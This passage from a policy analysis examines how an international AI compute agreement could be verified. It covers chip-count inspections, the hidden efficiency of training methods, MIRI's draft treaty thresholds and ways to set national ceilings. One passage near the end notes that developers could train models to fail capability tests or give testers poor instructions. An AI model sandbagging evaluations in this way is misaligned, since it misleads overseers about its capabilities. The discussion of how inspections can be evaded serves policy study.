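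The 81% share from diffusion follows from the same two figures. With a 12-month catch-up time, a simpler version of the model gives a share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan assumes the square-root return and the pace of compute growth rather than estimating them, and he chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The scenario begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering, so the catch-up times don't describe today's labs. When he doubled the time from the scenario's start to AI that surpasses human experts, from 18 to 36 months, the date when the agreement stops being worthwhile moved by only 0.2 months.

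The follower's own research speed of 0.13 is hard to reconcile with estimates of Chinese compute. Under the square-root rule, a follower with 1.7% of the leader's compute would have that speed, but China probably has about 6% to 14% of American AI compute. With equal methods, that would give a research speed of about 0.25 to 0.38 and, going by the table above, a catch-up time of roughly eight to nine and a half months. Either the 12-month catch-up time is too long, or Chinese labs get less research out of each chip than American ones do, or research depends on compute more strongly than the square root implies. Better evidence on any of these would help more than a more precise chip count.

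Gan also compares ways to lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which he uses to represent hardware restrictions, adds 1.3 months, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. If a follower depends on the leader as heavily as he assumes, limiting what it can copy delays it more than slowing the growth of its compute. For a follower that does most of its own research, slowing compute growth could cause the longer delay.

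### When chip ratios are a fair guide

Current chip stocks are large compared with the 10²⁶ FLOP in the first example. The table below uses the same assumptions to compare a state with China's estimated 2.8 million H100 equivalents to one with ten times as many.

| Compute required (FLOP) | Breakout time with 2.8 million chips | With 28 million chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 62 days | 60 days | 1.0 |
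| 10²⁷ | 84 days | 62 days | 1.3 |
| 10²⁸ | 296 days | 84 days | 3.5 |
| 10²⁹ | 2,422 days | 296 days | 8.2 |

For a system of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenfold lead in chips makes almost no difference to breakout time, because preparation takes most of the time on both sides. These figures assume that half of a country's chips can work as one machine, but chips spread over many sites could do so only at much lower utilization. Comparing the largest clusters would therefore give more useful breakout times for a single run than comparing national stocks.

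Chip ratios are a fair guide when both sides have similar methods, the smaller state must do most of the research itself, and the forbidden system needs far more compute than that state can deliver in a few months. They are a poor guide when the smaller state has a method its rival lacks, or when it already has a stronger model or can copy one. In the 10²⁸ case, if only the smaller state is three times as efficient, its breakout time falls from 296 days to 139.

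Even a ratio that accurately compares the two sides is a poor guide to how much warning either would have. If both states kept their chip stocks fixed and shared methods whose efficiency tripled each year, the chip ratio would still be ten after two years, but the smaller state's breakout time for the 10²⁸ system would have fallen from 296 days to 86.

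## What inspectors who count chips can and cannot see

Inspectors can supply some of the numbers in the breakout formula. They can count a state's chips and look up the chips' peak speed. With good access, they can also narrow down the share of chips that could work on one run and the share of peak speed those chips reach (u), but they cannot work out the efficiency factor (e) from any of this.

### What inspections measure

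Scher and Thiergart describe a basic inspection system that they thought governments could set up in less than a year. Each state declares its AI data centres and lists the chips in them. Inspectors visit, check the identification numbers of a random sample of chips against the list, and install cameras that would show anyone adding or removing chips. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, but analysts may struggle to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

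Inspectors can calculate an upper limit on compute from the number of chips and the hours they run. Power and network sensors can also give clues about the type of work. A large training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while inference needs only small groups of chips with little traffic between them. Scher and Thiergart consider such clues weak evidence between states that distrust each other. The clues become more useful if inspectors may read the code of an approved program once while recording how much power the chips draw. Inspectors can then compare later readings with the first ones and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes.

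Sensors count all the arithmetic a chip does, including work that better software would avoid. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a lab declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors need to know the model's design and how many tokens it trained on to work out the useful share. They can therefore measure even u only partly from outside.

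Suppose two labs each run 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of peak. Each gets about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and both draw the same power. If the second lab's methods need a third of the compute, the first lab would need 270 days to match its model. An inspector with perfect chip counts and power readings would see no difference between them.

### Why efficiency is hard to observe

Inspectors who count chips cannot see efficiency gains that come from code, training data and staff knowledge. A lab can adopt the Muon optimizer, for example, without buying chips or putting up a building. Better training data, which may account for much of V4.1-Flash's advantage over V4-Pro, is also hard to see from outside.

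A lab can also copy a method very easily. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a description of a training method takes up far less.

The size of an efficiency gain also becomes clear only when someone trains a model and tests it. DeepSeek's claim that V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro with about half the compute rests on two finished training runs and a long list of benchmarks. Small experiments can suggest how much a method will save at full scale, but they sometimes mislead. Inspectors can't learn e for an unbuilt system by asking its developers, because the developers themselves don't know it.

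Counting chips also reveals little about research on new methods. About half of the 36 methods in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore directly restricts some kinds of research as well as limiting training runs, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

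### What other verification measures would reveal

Scher and Thiergart call algorithmic progress a core difficulty of verification. Most of the measures they review are meant to detect whether a state is training a very large model, but several would also provide some information about efficiency. The table's last column gives their November 2024 estimates of how long each measure would take to develop.

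| Measure | Would it reveal the method? | Would it reveal the compute saved? | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training records | Yes, for declared runs | Yes, together with test scores | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of declared runs | Only if both sides want it to | Yes, together with test scores | 1 to 5 years |
| Reading code and data | Yes | Only roughly | Little development needed |
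| Testing finished models | No | Yes, if the compute is known | 1 to 4 years, to prove which model is being tested |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Often | Only as a claim | Under 1 year |

Full training records would contain everything needed to repeat a run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Anyone who read them could learn how the lab trains its models. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the records encrypted and opening them only in a data centre that both sides trust.

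In that data centre, a verifier could repeat short stretches of the run. The verifier starts from one saved copy of the model, trains it on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. This takes far less compute than the original run. Repeating 1% of V4-Pro's pre-training, for example, would take about three days on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

The data centre could also report only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the run stayed below a certain number of FLOP or whether the model reached a certain test score. With both answers, the other side could estimate a lab's efficiency without learning its methods. This measure does that better than any other on the list, but it depends on both states trusting the facility not to leak. Scher and Thiergart think this could require new AI hardware or very strict security.

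Inspectors who read a lab's code would learn which methods it uses, such as its optimizer or type of attention. They could then look up published measurements of how much each method saves, but savings from different methods overlap, and nobody outside the lab may have measured a new one. Training data is harder to judge by reading, because a lab's collection may run to tens of trillions of tokens and its value shows only in the trained model. Code access is also politically difficult. Scher and Thiergart write that in a tense international situation, model code and weights could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. They suggest that a trusted AI system might one day review the code and report only a conclusion, if developers can make one reliable enough.

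Tests of finished models measure capability directly. If inspectors also know the training compute, they can estimate efficiency from the formula relating capability to compute. If two models used the same training compute and one scores 0.18 higher on the 2025 scale, its developer's methods are e^(0.18 ÷ 0.168), or about 2.9, times as efficient. Small errors in the capability score cause large errors in this estimate. If testers underestimate a model's score by 0.1, about a tenth of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, they underestimate its developer's efficiency by a factor of 1.8.

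Errors of that size are plausible, because test scores depend on how well the testers use the model. V4.1-Flash's score on one software engineering test varied by almost nine points depending on the program it ran in. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing is still young. Testers must also know that they have the right model. One way is to have secure hardware calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code, which inspectors compare with the fingerprint of the model in use. In late 2024, Nvidia's secure mode for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and a large model needs more than one.

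Interviews and whistleblowers are the only measures on the list that could reveal an efficiency gain before a lab uses it in a large run, because staff know which small experiments have worked. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held on neutral ground and whistleblowers given guarantees such as asylum. An interviewee could say that a new method cuts compute by two-thirds, but inspectors couldn't confirm the number without a training run. Barnett thinks interviews are practical partly because few people can advance the frontier. If AI systems take over much of the research, interviews with human researchers will reveal less.

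A recent voluntary audit shows how little inspectors may learn when companies control the answers. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, describes it in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*. METR sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta questions about the risk of losing control of their models. Every question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wanted from the published report. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. The audit did not cover efficiency, and its rules would have made a question about efficient training methods even harder to justify.

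### Research transparency in Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by requiring far more openness from AI labs, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. During the pause described in Plan A, its proposal for a US–China agreement, both countries would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips, and labs would train models only in audited data centres.

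Labs would also publish their research under what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. The public could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and the curves that show how well a recipe uses compute. Outsiders could also buy compute and run the same experiments as the labs' own staff. Model weights, customer data and a significant part of the training data would stay secret.

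To protect the weights, the group would limit the flow of information out of research data centres to about one megabyte per second. This would do almost nothing to contain the training methods. At that speed, K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would take 16 days to transfer, but a 100-page description of how to train K3 would take less than a second.

If it worked, this system would largely solve the problem of observing efficiency, because each government could read the other's methods and measure how much compute they save. It would also make chip counts more useful for comparing the two countries, since both could use the same methods. The exception is training data, much of which Plan A would keep secret.

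The AI Futures Project also considered stricter versions. In one, auditors work alongside researchers inside a secured area and publish edited reports. In the strictest, nobody who knows the methods may leave or communicate with the outside. The group roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% with edited reports and 14% under the strictest version. It still chose full transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects and thinks more outside experts would make for better rules. To limit what can leak, Plan A would also slow the discovery of new methods.

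The obvious objection is that neither companies nor governments will agree to this. Methods are among a leading lab's most valuable assets, and competitors could use them immediately. The METR employee likes the proposal but writes that governments would have to force the most powerful companies in the world to wipe out nearly all of their intellectual property, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project itself expects leading companies and large parts of the US government to oppose it. Chinese labs would lose less because they already publish many of their methods.

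Supporters reply that sharing methods would remove a reason to race, because no company could keep a discovery to itself. This is only partly convincing, because Epoch AI estimates that a lab needs about three months for a new training run after it learns a rival's method, which is a valuable lead when Chinese models trail by about seven months. The METR employee expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside audits, which would leave them knowing less about each other's efficiency.

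### When transparency threatens security

The resistance to sharing methods fits a wider pattern in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states spend so much on weapons when agreed limits could leave both sides better off. It argues that fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove that it complies by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn things that would help their own country in a conflict.

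In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches for it. An agreement without inspections can hold only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves the two states, G is what the arming state gains if it succeeds rather than being caught, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the discount factor for future payoffs. With δ close to 1, λ at 10%, S at 1, G at 5 and k at 0.1, the agreement holds only if τ is at least a third.

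Inspections raise τ, but they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If the improvement is too large, that state gains more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. When the two effects are closely tied, no level of openness satisfies both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had no weapons to hide, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most deals between the superpowers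 covered weapons that each could monitor from outside, and they agreed to inspections only when both thought the risk was small.

Inspectors can count chips, as they can warships, but they can't count secret methods. Satellites can't count chips, however, so inspectors have to go inside the buildings that hold them. These visits create a security risk because they reveal where a country's computing power is, though knowing how many chips a building holds does not help the inspecting country train a better model. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military sites to reduce the risk.

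Knowledge of training methods does help the inspectors' own country. If inspectors from the state with 100,000 chips in the earlier example brought home a method that needs a third of the compute, that state could break out about six weeks sooner. The same information would let it estimate its rival's breakout time, so it is hard to separate monitoring from this advantage. The problem is worse for AI methods than for most weapons, because seeing a missile does not give inspectors the means to build one. Gan's model omits this risk because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The MIRI draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

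The civilian value of AI also makes inspection harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that states want to limit military competition without giving up useful civilian technology. The efficient methods that would speed up a forbidden training run also make ordinary chatbots cheaper, so a state can't show inspectors the dangerous methods while keeping its commercial ones private.

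States sometimes accept intrusive inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. But the history suggests that governments will accept chip counts well before they open their training code. Re-running declared training runs in a trusted data centre is a promising compromise because each side could learn how efficient the other is without learning its methods, though nobody has yet built such a facility for rival states.

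### What outsiders can already work out

Anyone can estimate the efficiency of several Chinese labs without any agreement. Technical reports like DeepSeek's contain enough information to estimate training compute, and published weights let outsiders test the models. Researchers have also used the weights to identify the type of chip that generated a model's starting values.

American labs reveal much less about their strongest models. MIRI's draft treaty includes a chart of training compute for notable models, with the caveat that only some of the estimates are confident because public data is lacking. Whether a model's compute can be estimated confidently depends on whether its developer publishes, not on where it is based. In the earlier table of Epoch AI's estimates, only DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are rated "confident", and both have published weights.

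The secrecy of American labs also makes it harder to judge Chinese ones. The estimate that Moonshot is about three times as efficient as OpenAI depends on Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5's training compute. If GPT-5 took a third as much compute as that, the two companies are about equally efficient, and if it took three times as much, Moonshot is about nine times as efficient.

Published weights don't show how many tokens a model was trained on, which is why estimates of K3's training compute vary so widely. They also reveal little about how a lab selected its data or which experiments led to the final training method.

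### If the labs stopped publishing

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese efficiency comes from what the labs choose to publish, and they could stop publishing it, as Alibaba may already be doing. An agreement could encourage labs to stop if a country's published efficiency counted against it in the negotiations.

If labs stopped publishing but still sold access to their models, outsiders could test capability but would have to guess the training compute from the lab's chips. A lab that ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% of peak performance would have delivered about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The final training run might have used almost all of that, or about a tenth if its share matched the share of spending estimated for OpenAI in 2024. Estimates of the lab's efficiency would differ by a factor of ten, even with an exact chip count. If the labs kept their best models private, outsiders could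 not measure capability either.

Old publications would still indicate a lab's minimum efficiency, since the lab can presumably still use the methods it has published. But this minimum would become less informative each year. If efficiency continued to triple annually, a lab could be nine times as efficient two years after its last report as that report showed.

In the earlier 10²⁸ FLOP example, a ninefold efficiency gain cut the smaller state's breakout time from 296 days to 86. Inspectors who had counted every chip but had only two-year-old reports on efficiency could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

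## Setting national compute ceilings when efficiency differs and changes

Inspectors could give negotiators an accurate count of a country's chips, but only a rough and perhaps outdated estimate of what the country can do with them. A treaty still has to contain numbers, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, shows what they might look like.

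### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which limits compute in four ways.

| What it limits | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Larger runs are illegal |
| A post-training run | 10²³ FLOP | Larger runs are illegal |
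| An unreported training run | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| An unmonitored group of linked chips | 16 H100 equivalents | Larger groups must be in declared data centres |

The main limit is low enough that every Chinese model in the earlier table of pre-training estimates would exceed it, and MIRI's researchers counted 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous either, so they chose a level below the one they expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods, which leaves some room for better methods. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, and the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

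By MIRI's calculation, a cluster at the 16-chip limit, using H100s at half of their 8-bit peak, would take about a week to reach the 10²² FLOP threshold and two years to reach the illegal size of 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do a small training run unnoticed, but an illegal one would be impractical.

The draft's counting rules close two of the gaps described in earlier sections. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, although a chip needs only about half the time for it, so a lab can't fit a larger run under the limit by using lower-precision numbers. It also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB. Fourteen H20s would exceed this, even though their combined peak speed is about that of two H100s.

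The post-training limit is mainly for models that exist before the agreement starts, such as K3. A treaty can't make people delete the copies they have downloaded, but it can forbid large changes to them. For K3, 10²³ FLOP would be enough for about 1.2 million attempts of 100,000 tokens, at eight FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 would have broken the limit whether it took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as the published cost suggests, or 6 × 10²³, as Epoch AI's estimates imply. Since the limit applies to each run, negotiators would also need a rule for several runs in a row on the same model.

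The draft also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, on training across many small sites, and on ways to sharply reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. That would keep the efficiency factor for declared runs largely constant, because a developer with a better method could not legally use it.

MIRI's researchers say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here because when the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the cluster that inspectors must watch. They also cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump could come with little warning.

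If methods improved anyway, the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds. It would track progress by testing models trained within the limits. Its director could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

MIRI's researchers accept that the draft agreement sacrifices useful AI, gives up the American lead and could leak secrets through inspections. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks, so their case depends heavily on whether the reader thinks the risk is anywhere near that high. Others could object that the draft is too weak because it lets countries keep their chips. The breakout formula implies that a state with China's estimated stock could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model about two months after breaking the agreement. The researchers acknowledge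 that destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen breakout to a decade or more. They chose not to propose this because they want people to keep using today's models and are optimistic about verification.

Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, only four of which set thresholds for training runs. The strictest is MIRI's, at 10²⁴ FLOP. One proposal bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two ban runs above 10²⁷. The last two also cap cluster speed at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

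### How a fixed threshold ages

If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor r each year, the time until it falls from C to a lower amount c is:

years = ln(C ÷ c) ÷ ln r

| Fall in compute per year | Years until 10 times less is enough | 100 times less | 1,000 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

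A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the most the MIRI draft allows, would need 10²² after 4.2 years at the slowest rate of efficiency improvement and 1.1 years at the fastest. A developer could then train it without telling anyone, in about a week on 16 H100s. A single H100 would take about four months, if the model fit in its memory. At the same rates, efficiency gains would cover the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest proposals in 1.7 to 6.3 years.

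The right row depends on whether a lab has already reached the capability. The rates of 16 and 60 describe how quickly labs repeat what another lab has done, so they suit the level of K3, which anyone can study. K3's pre-training took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more. At 16 times a year, developers could train a model as good as K3 within the 10²⁴ limit after about ten months or a little longer. For a capability that no lab has reached, three to six times a year is a better guide, because developers have no existing model to copy.

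A treaty that restricted both chips and research would slow all of these rates by an unknown amount. It might slow research overall more than it slowed the rate at which thresholds become outdated. Barnett noted in his study of 36 methods that strong caps could steer researchers towards methods that suit models trained with little compute, which are the methods that make thresholds outdated.

The cluster limit also has to fall as efficiency improves. If 16 H100s is the right limit today and efficiency triples each year, the limit should be about five after one year and about one after two and a half. MIRI's researchers suggest that negotiators might have to lower it to eight, which would offset less than eight months of progress at that rate. They also expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

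*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews ways around a training threshold besides better pre-training methods, including longer reasoning, distillation and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. It cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. MIRI's post-training limit partly addresses fine-tuning, but neither the 10²⁴ nor the 10²³ limit counts longer reasoning.

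### When compute limits stop working

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI through such limits. Training thresholds work only as long as advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold stay harmless. He expects better methods to undermine both conditions. Governments would first have to lower the threshold for monitored clusters, and later small unmonitored clusters would be enough to train a dangerous model. He thinks compute limits would probably become infeasible at some point, for example when a single consumer graphics card could train such a model.

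A rough calculation shows how far away that is. A fast gaming card has a peak of about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so running at 35% of peak for a year it delivers about 10²¹ FLOP. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement would have to fall about 100,000-fold. That would take ten and a half years if the requirement fell 3-fold each year, six and a half if it fell 6-fold and just under three if it fell 60-fold. These times are closer to lower bounds than to forecasts, because a model that fits on such a card might never be capable enough to be dangerous. Long before then, inspectors would have to find clusters of a few dozen chips.

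Other developments could bring the date forward. If developers learned to train one large model across many permitted clusters, the cluster limit would be much less effective. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the MIRI draft does, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Longer reasoning by models is a smaller threat if dangerous amounts of it need large clusters that inspectors already watch.

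Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back a published method. He also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. Alone, that argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. But most of what he recommends for now would impose a fairly small burden, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

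He also says that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Whether "a few months" is right depends on how fast efficiency improves. If it improved 60-fold a year, a threshold would be 2.8 times too high after three months, but at threefold a year it would be only about 1.3 times too high, which a modest margin could absorb.

### Equal chips for both countries

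The MIRI draft limits training runs and clusters, and its council could limit yearly chip production, but it gives no country a ceiling on its total stock. Negotiators could derive one from the breakout formula by deciding how much warning they want:

N = C ÷ ((T − F) × s × p × u × e)

Suppose they want a year's warning of a system that takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. As before, preparation takes 60 days, and a state uses half of its chips at 35% of peak. With an efficiency factor of 1, the ceiling is about 2.2 million H100 equivalents.

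If both countries got this ceiling, inspectors would only have to count chips. China would give up about a fifth of its estimated 2.8 million H100 equivalents. If the United States holds 72% of ChinaTalk's world total, it has roughly 14 million and would lose about 85% of them, including many chips that now serve customers.

China would probably welcome that, and the US government would almost certainly reject it. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the two leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI would not affect competition between the countries, and that the United States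 was tightening its limits on chips.

Ceilings in proportion to current stocks would have the opposite problem. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The naval treaty of 1922 set similarly unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

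Equal chips would also make parity more likely. Gan finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a secret advance would have to produce a long lead to be decisive. Once chips are equal, better methods become the main way to get ahead, so each country would have a reason to put more researchers on efficiency and publish less of their findings.

### Lowering limits on a schedule

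A treaty could lower its limits automatically, for example by a factor of three each year. After two years, MIRI's training threshold would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³, and the 2.2-million-chip ceiling would fall to about 240,000. This would avoid comparing the two countries' efficiency, but it would require an estimate of how fast the best known methods were improving.

The main advantage is that the limits tighten unless both sides agree to stop. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, either power can block a lower threshold after 30 days, and the country that expects to gain from looser limits has a strong incentive to do so.

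If the limit falls at the wrong rate, the error grows each year. If methods improve sixfold a year and the limit falls threefold, the effective compute the treaty allows doubles each year and is eight times as high after three years. If a research ban holds progress to 1.35 times a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for small training runs, the same limit becomes 11 times too strict after three years.

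Both countries would dislike a falling chip ceiling. The United States would lose more chips, while China would have to scrap the output of factories it is building at great expense. Both would lose less under a falling limit on training runs, but the United States might object if it believed Chinese labs were better at training with little compute. Developers would also have an incentive to work on efficiency to stay in business, which would speed up the progress that the schedule is meant to offset.

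Regular reviews are more flexible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests an expert panel that often revises the limits and calibrates them with model tests. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects states to renegotiate continually and sometimes loosen limits. Its proposal depends on chips with built-in compliance hardware, but the paper notes that a country with its own chip industry could make chips without that hardware. China could do this more easily than most countries.

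Frequent renegotiation gives each country a reason to influence the evidence. A country that wanted looser limits could hold back its best methods to make progress look slow.

### Limits on tested capability

If the treaty banned models above a certain test score, it would not need to adjust for efficiency. A country that reached the score with a third of the compute would face the same limit as everyone else. Testers would have to measure what each finished model can do, and inspectors would have to make sure developers submitted every model.

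A tester may find that a model is too capable only after it exists, and its developer may then be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Testing saved versions during training would help, and MIRI's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. But a model can gain a lot from post-training after its last test, as V4.1-Flash did. Scher and Thiergart think ideal agreements might require international approval of a safety case for each model, but their report uses compute thresholds because AI safety is still too poorly understood.

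A common score limit would bind the United States first because its models are ahead, and China could catch up without breaking the limit. American officials would see that as giving up their lead. Both governments would worry about giving the other's testers access to their models. To reduce this worry, the MIRI draft has the technical body run the tests and give governments only summaries.

If limits depended only on capability tests, developers would be tempted to make their models look weak, for example by training them to fail certain questions or giving testers poor instructions for using them. Capability tests are therefore more useful for checking whether a compute limit is still low enough than as the only limit.

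### A safety margin

Negotiators could also set the ceiling by assuming that every country is more efficient than anyone has shown. The table gives the breakout time for the 10²⁸ FLOP system under ceilings calculated for three levels of efficiency.

| Ceiling (H100 equivalents) | Breakout time, e = 1 | e = 3 | e = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 365 days | 162 days | 94 days |
| 720,000 | 975 days | 365 days | 162 days |
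| 240,000 | 2,805 days | 975 days | 365 days |

With a ceiling of 240,000 chips, the other side would have at least a year's warning even if a country had secretly made its methods nine times as efficient. This ninefold margin allows for uncertainty about current efficiency, but it would need to be restored as methods improve. It would last two years if efficiency improved threefold each year and about half a year if it improved 60-fold each year.

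MIRI's training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP already includes a margin of this kind. DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI's researchers considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3.4 times as much compute to train. That margin would be gone in 13 months if training efficiency improved threefold each year, or in eight months if it improved sixfold. The true margin may be larger, since V3 wasn't catastrophically dangerous.

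Negotiators can set a margin by agreeing on a worst case, without measuring any one country's efficiency. Both countries would give up chips they could otherwise use for ordinary purposes. The United States would give up more, and each country would suspect the other of exaggerating the worst case to make it disarm further. But a margin doesn't penalise a lab for publishing, and if negotiators base the worst case on how much they don't know, more openness could even raise the ceiling for both countries.

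### Dividing chips by a national efficiency factor

If Chinese labs get three times as much out of each chip, it may seem fair to allow China a third as many chips as the United States. In the example, the United States would get 2.2 million chips and China 720,000, and each would need a year to break out.

If American labs adopted the Chinese methods, the American breakout time would fall to 162 days, while China's would stay at 365. The treaty would have given the United States three times as many chips because its methods were worse, and American labs could then copy the better ones. Labs can adopt a published method within months, but a treaty ceiling has to last for years. If negotiators corrected the ceilings after each exchange of methods, both countries would end up with 720,000 chips, the ceiling for the best methods either had.

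The factor is also very hard to measure, because it requires knowing the training compute and test scores of leading models in both countries. Moonshot is estimated to be about three times as efficient as OpenAI, but the range is 1.2 to 4, without counting any uncertainty in the figure for GPT-5. Dividing 2.2 million chips by a factor in this range gives anywhere from 550,000 to 1.8 million. It also isn't clear which labs should represent a country, since American labs differ from each other at least as much as they differ from Chinese ones.

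Each government would want its own efficiency factor to be low and its rival's to be high. A factor based on public evidence would put China at a disadvantage because its labs publish openly, and the labs could respond by publishing less, deliberately training a poor model for the inspectors or withholding their best results until after the talks. China would also see the lower ceiling as a penalty for having learned to manage with few chips under American export controls. The United States might like the result, but defending it would require American labs to reveal how efficient they are.

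A country's efficiency could still matter where methods don't spread. Training data, which labs describe poorly, is the most likely case. A country could also develop a new method in a secret programme and not share it. The MIRI draft might make such a lead last longer, since it would forbid researchers from publishing restricted work. If everyone else stopped improving their methods, a country that cheated could build up an advantage that rivals wouldn't learn about from journals or released models.

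Even then, the estimate is more useful for a government's own planning than as a number in a treaty. If American analysts suspect that China has a threefold advantage, they can plan for 162 days of warning instead of a year and put more effort into detecting preparations. Chinese analysts can do the same for the United States. Neither government has to persuade the other that its estimate is right, and neither gives its labs a reason to hide their work from the treaty's inspectors.
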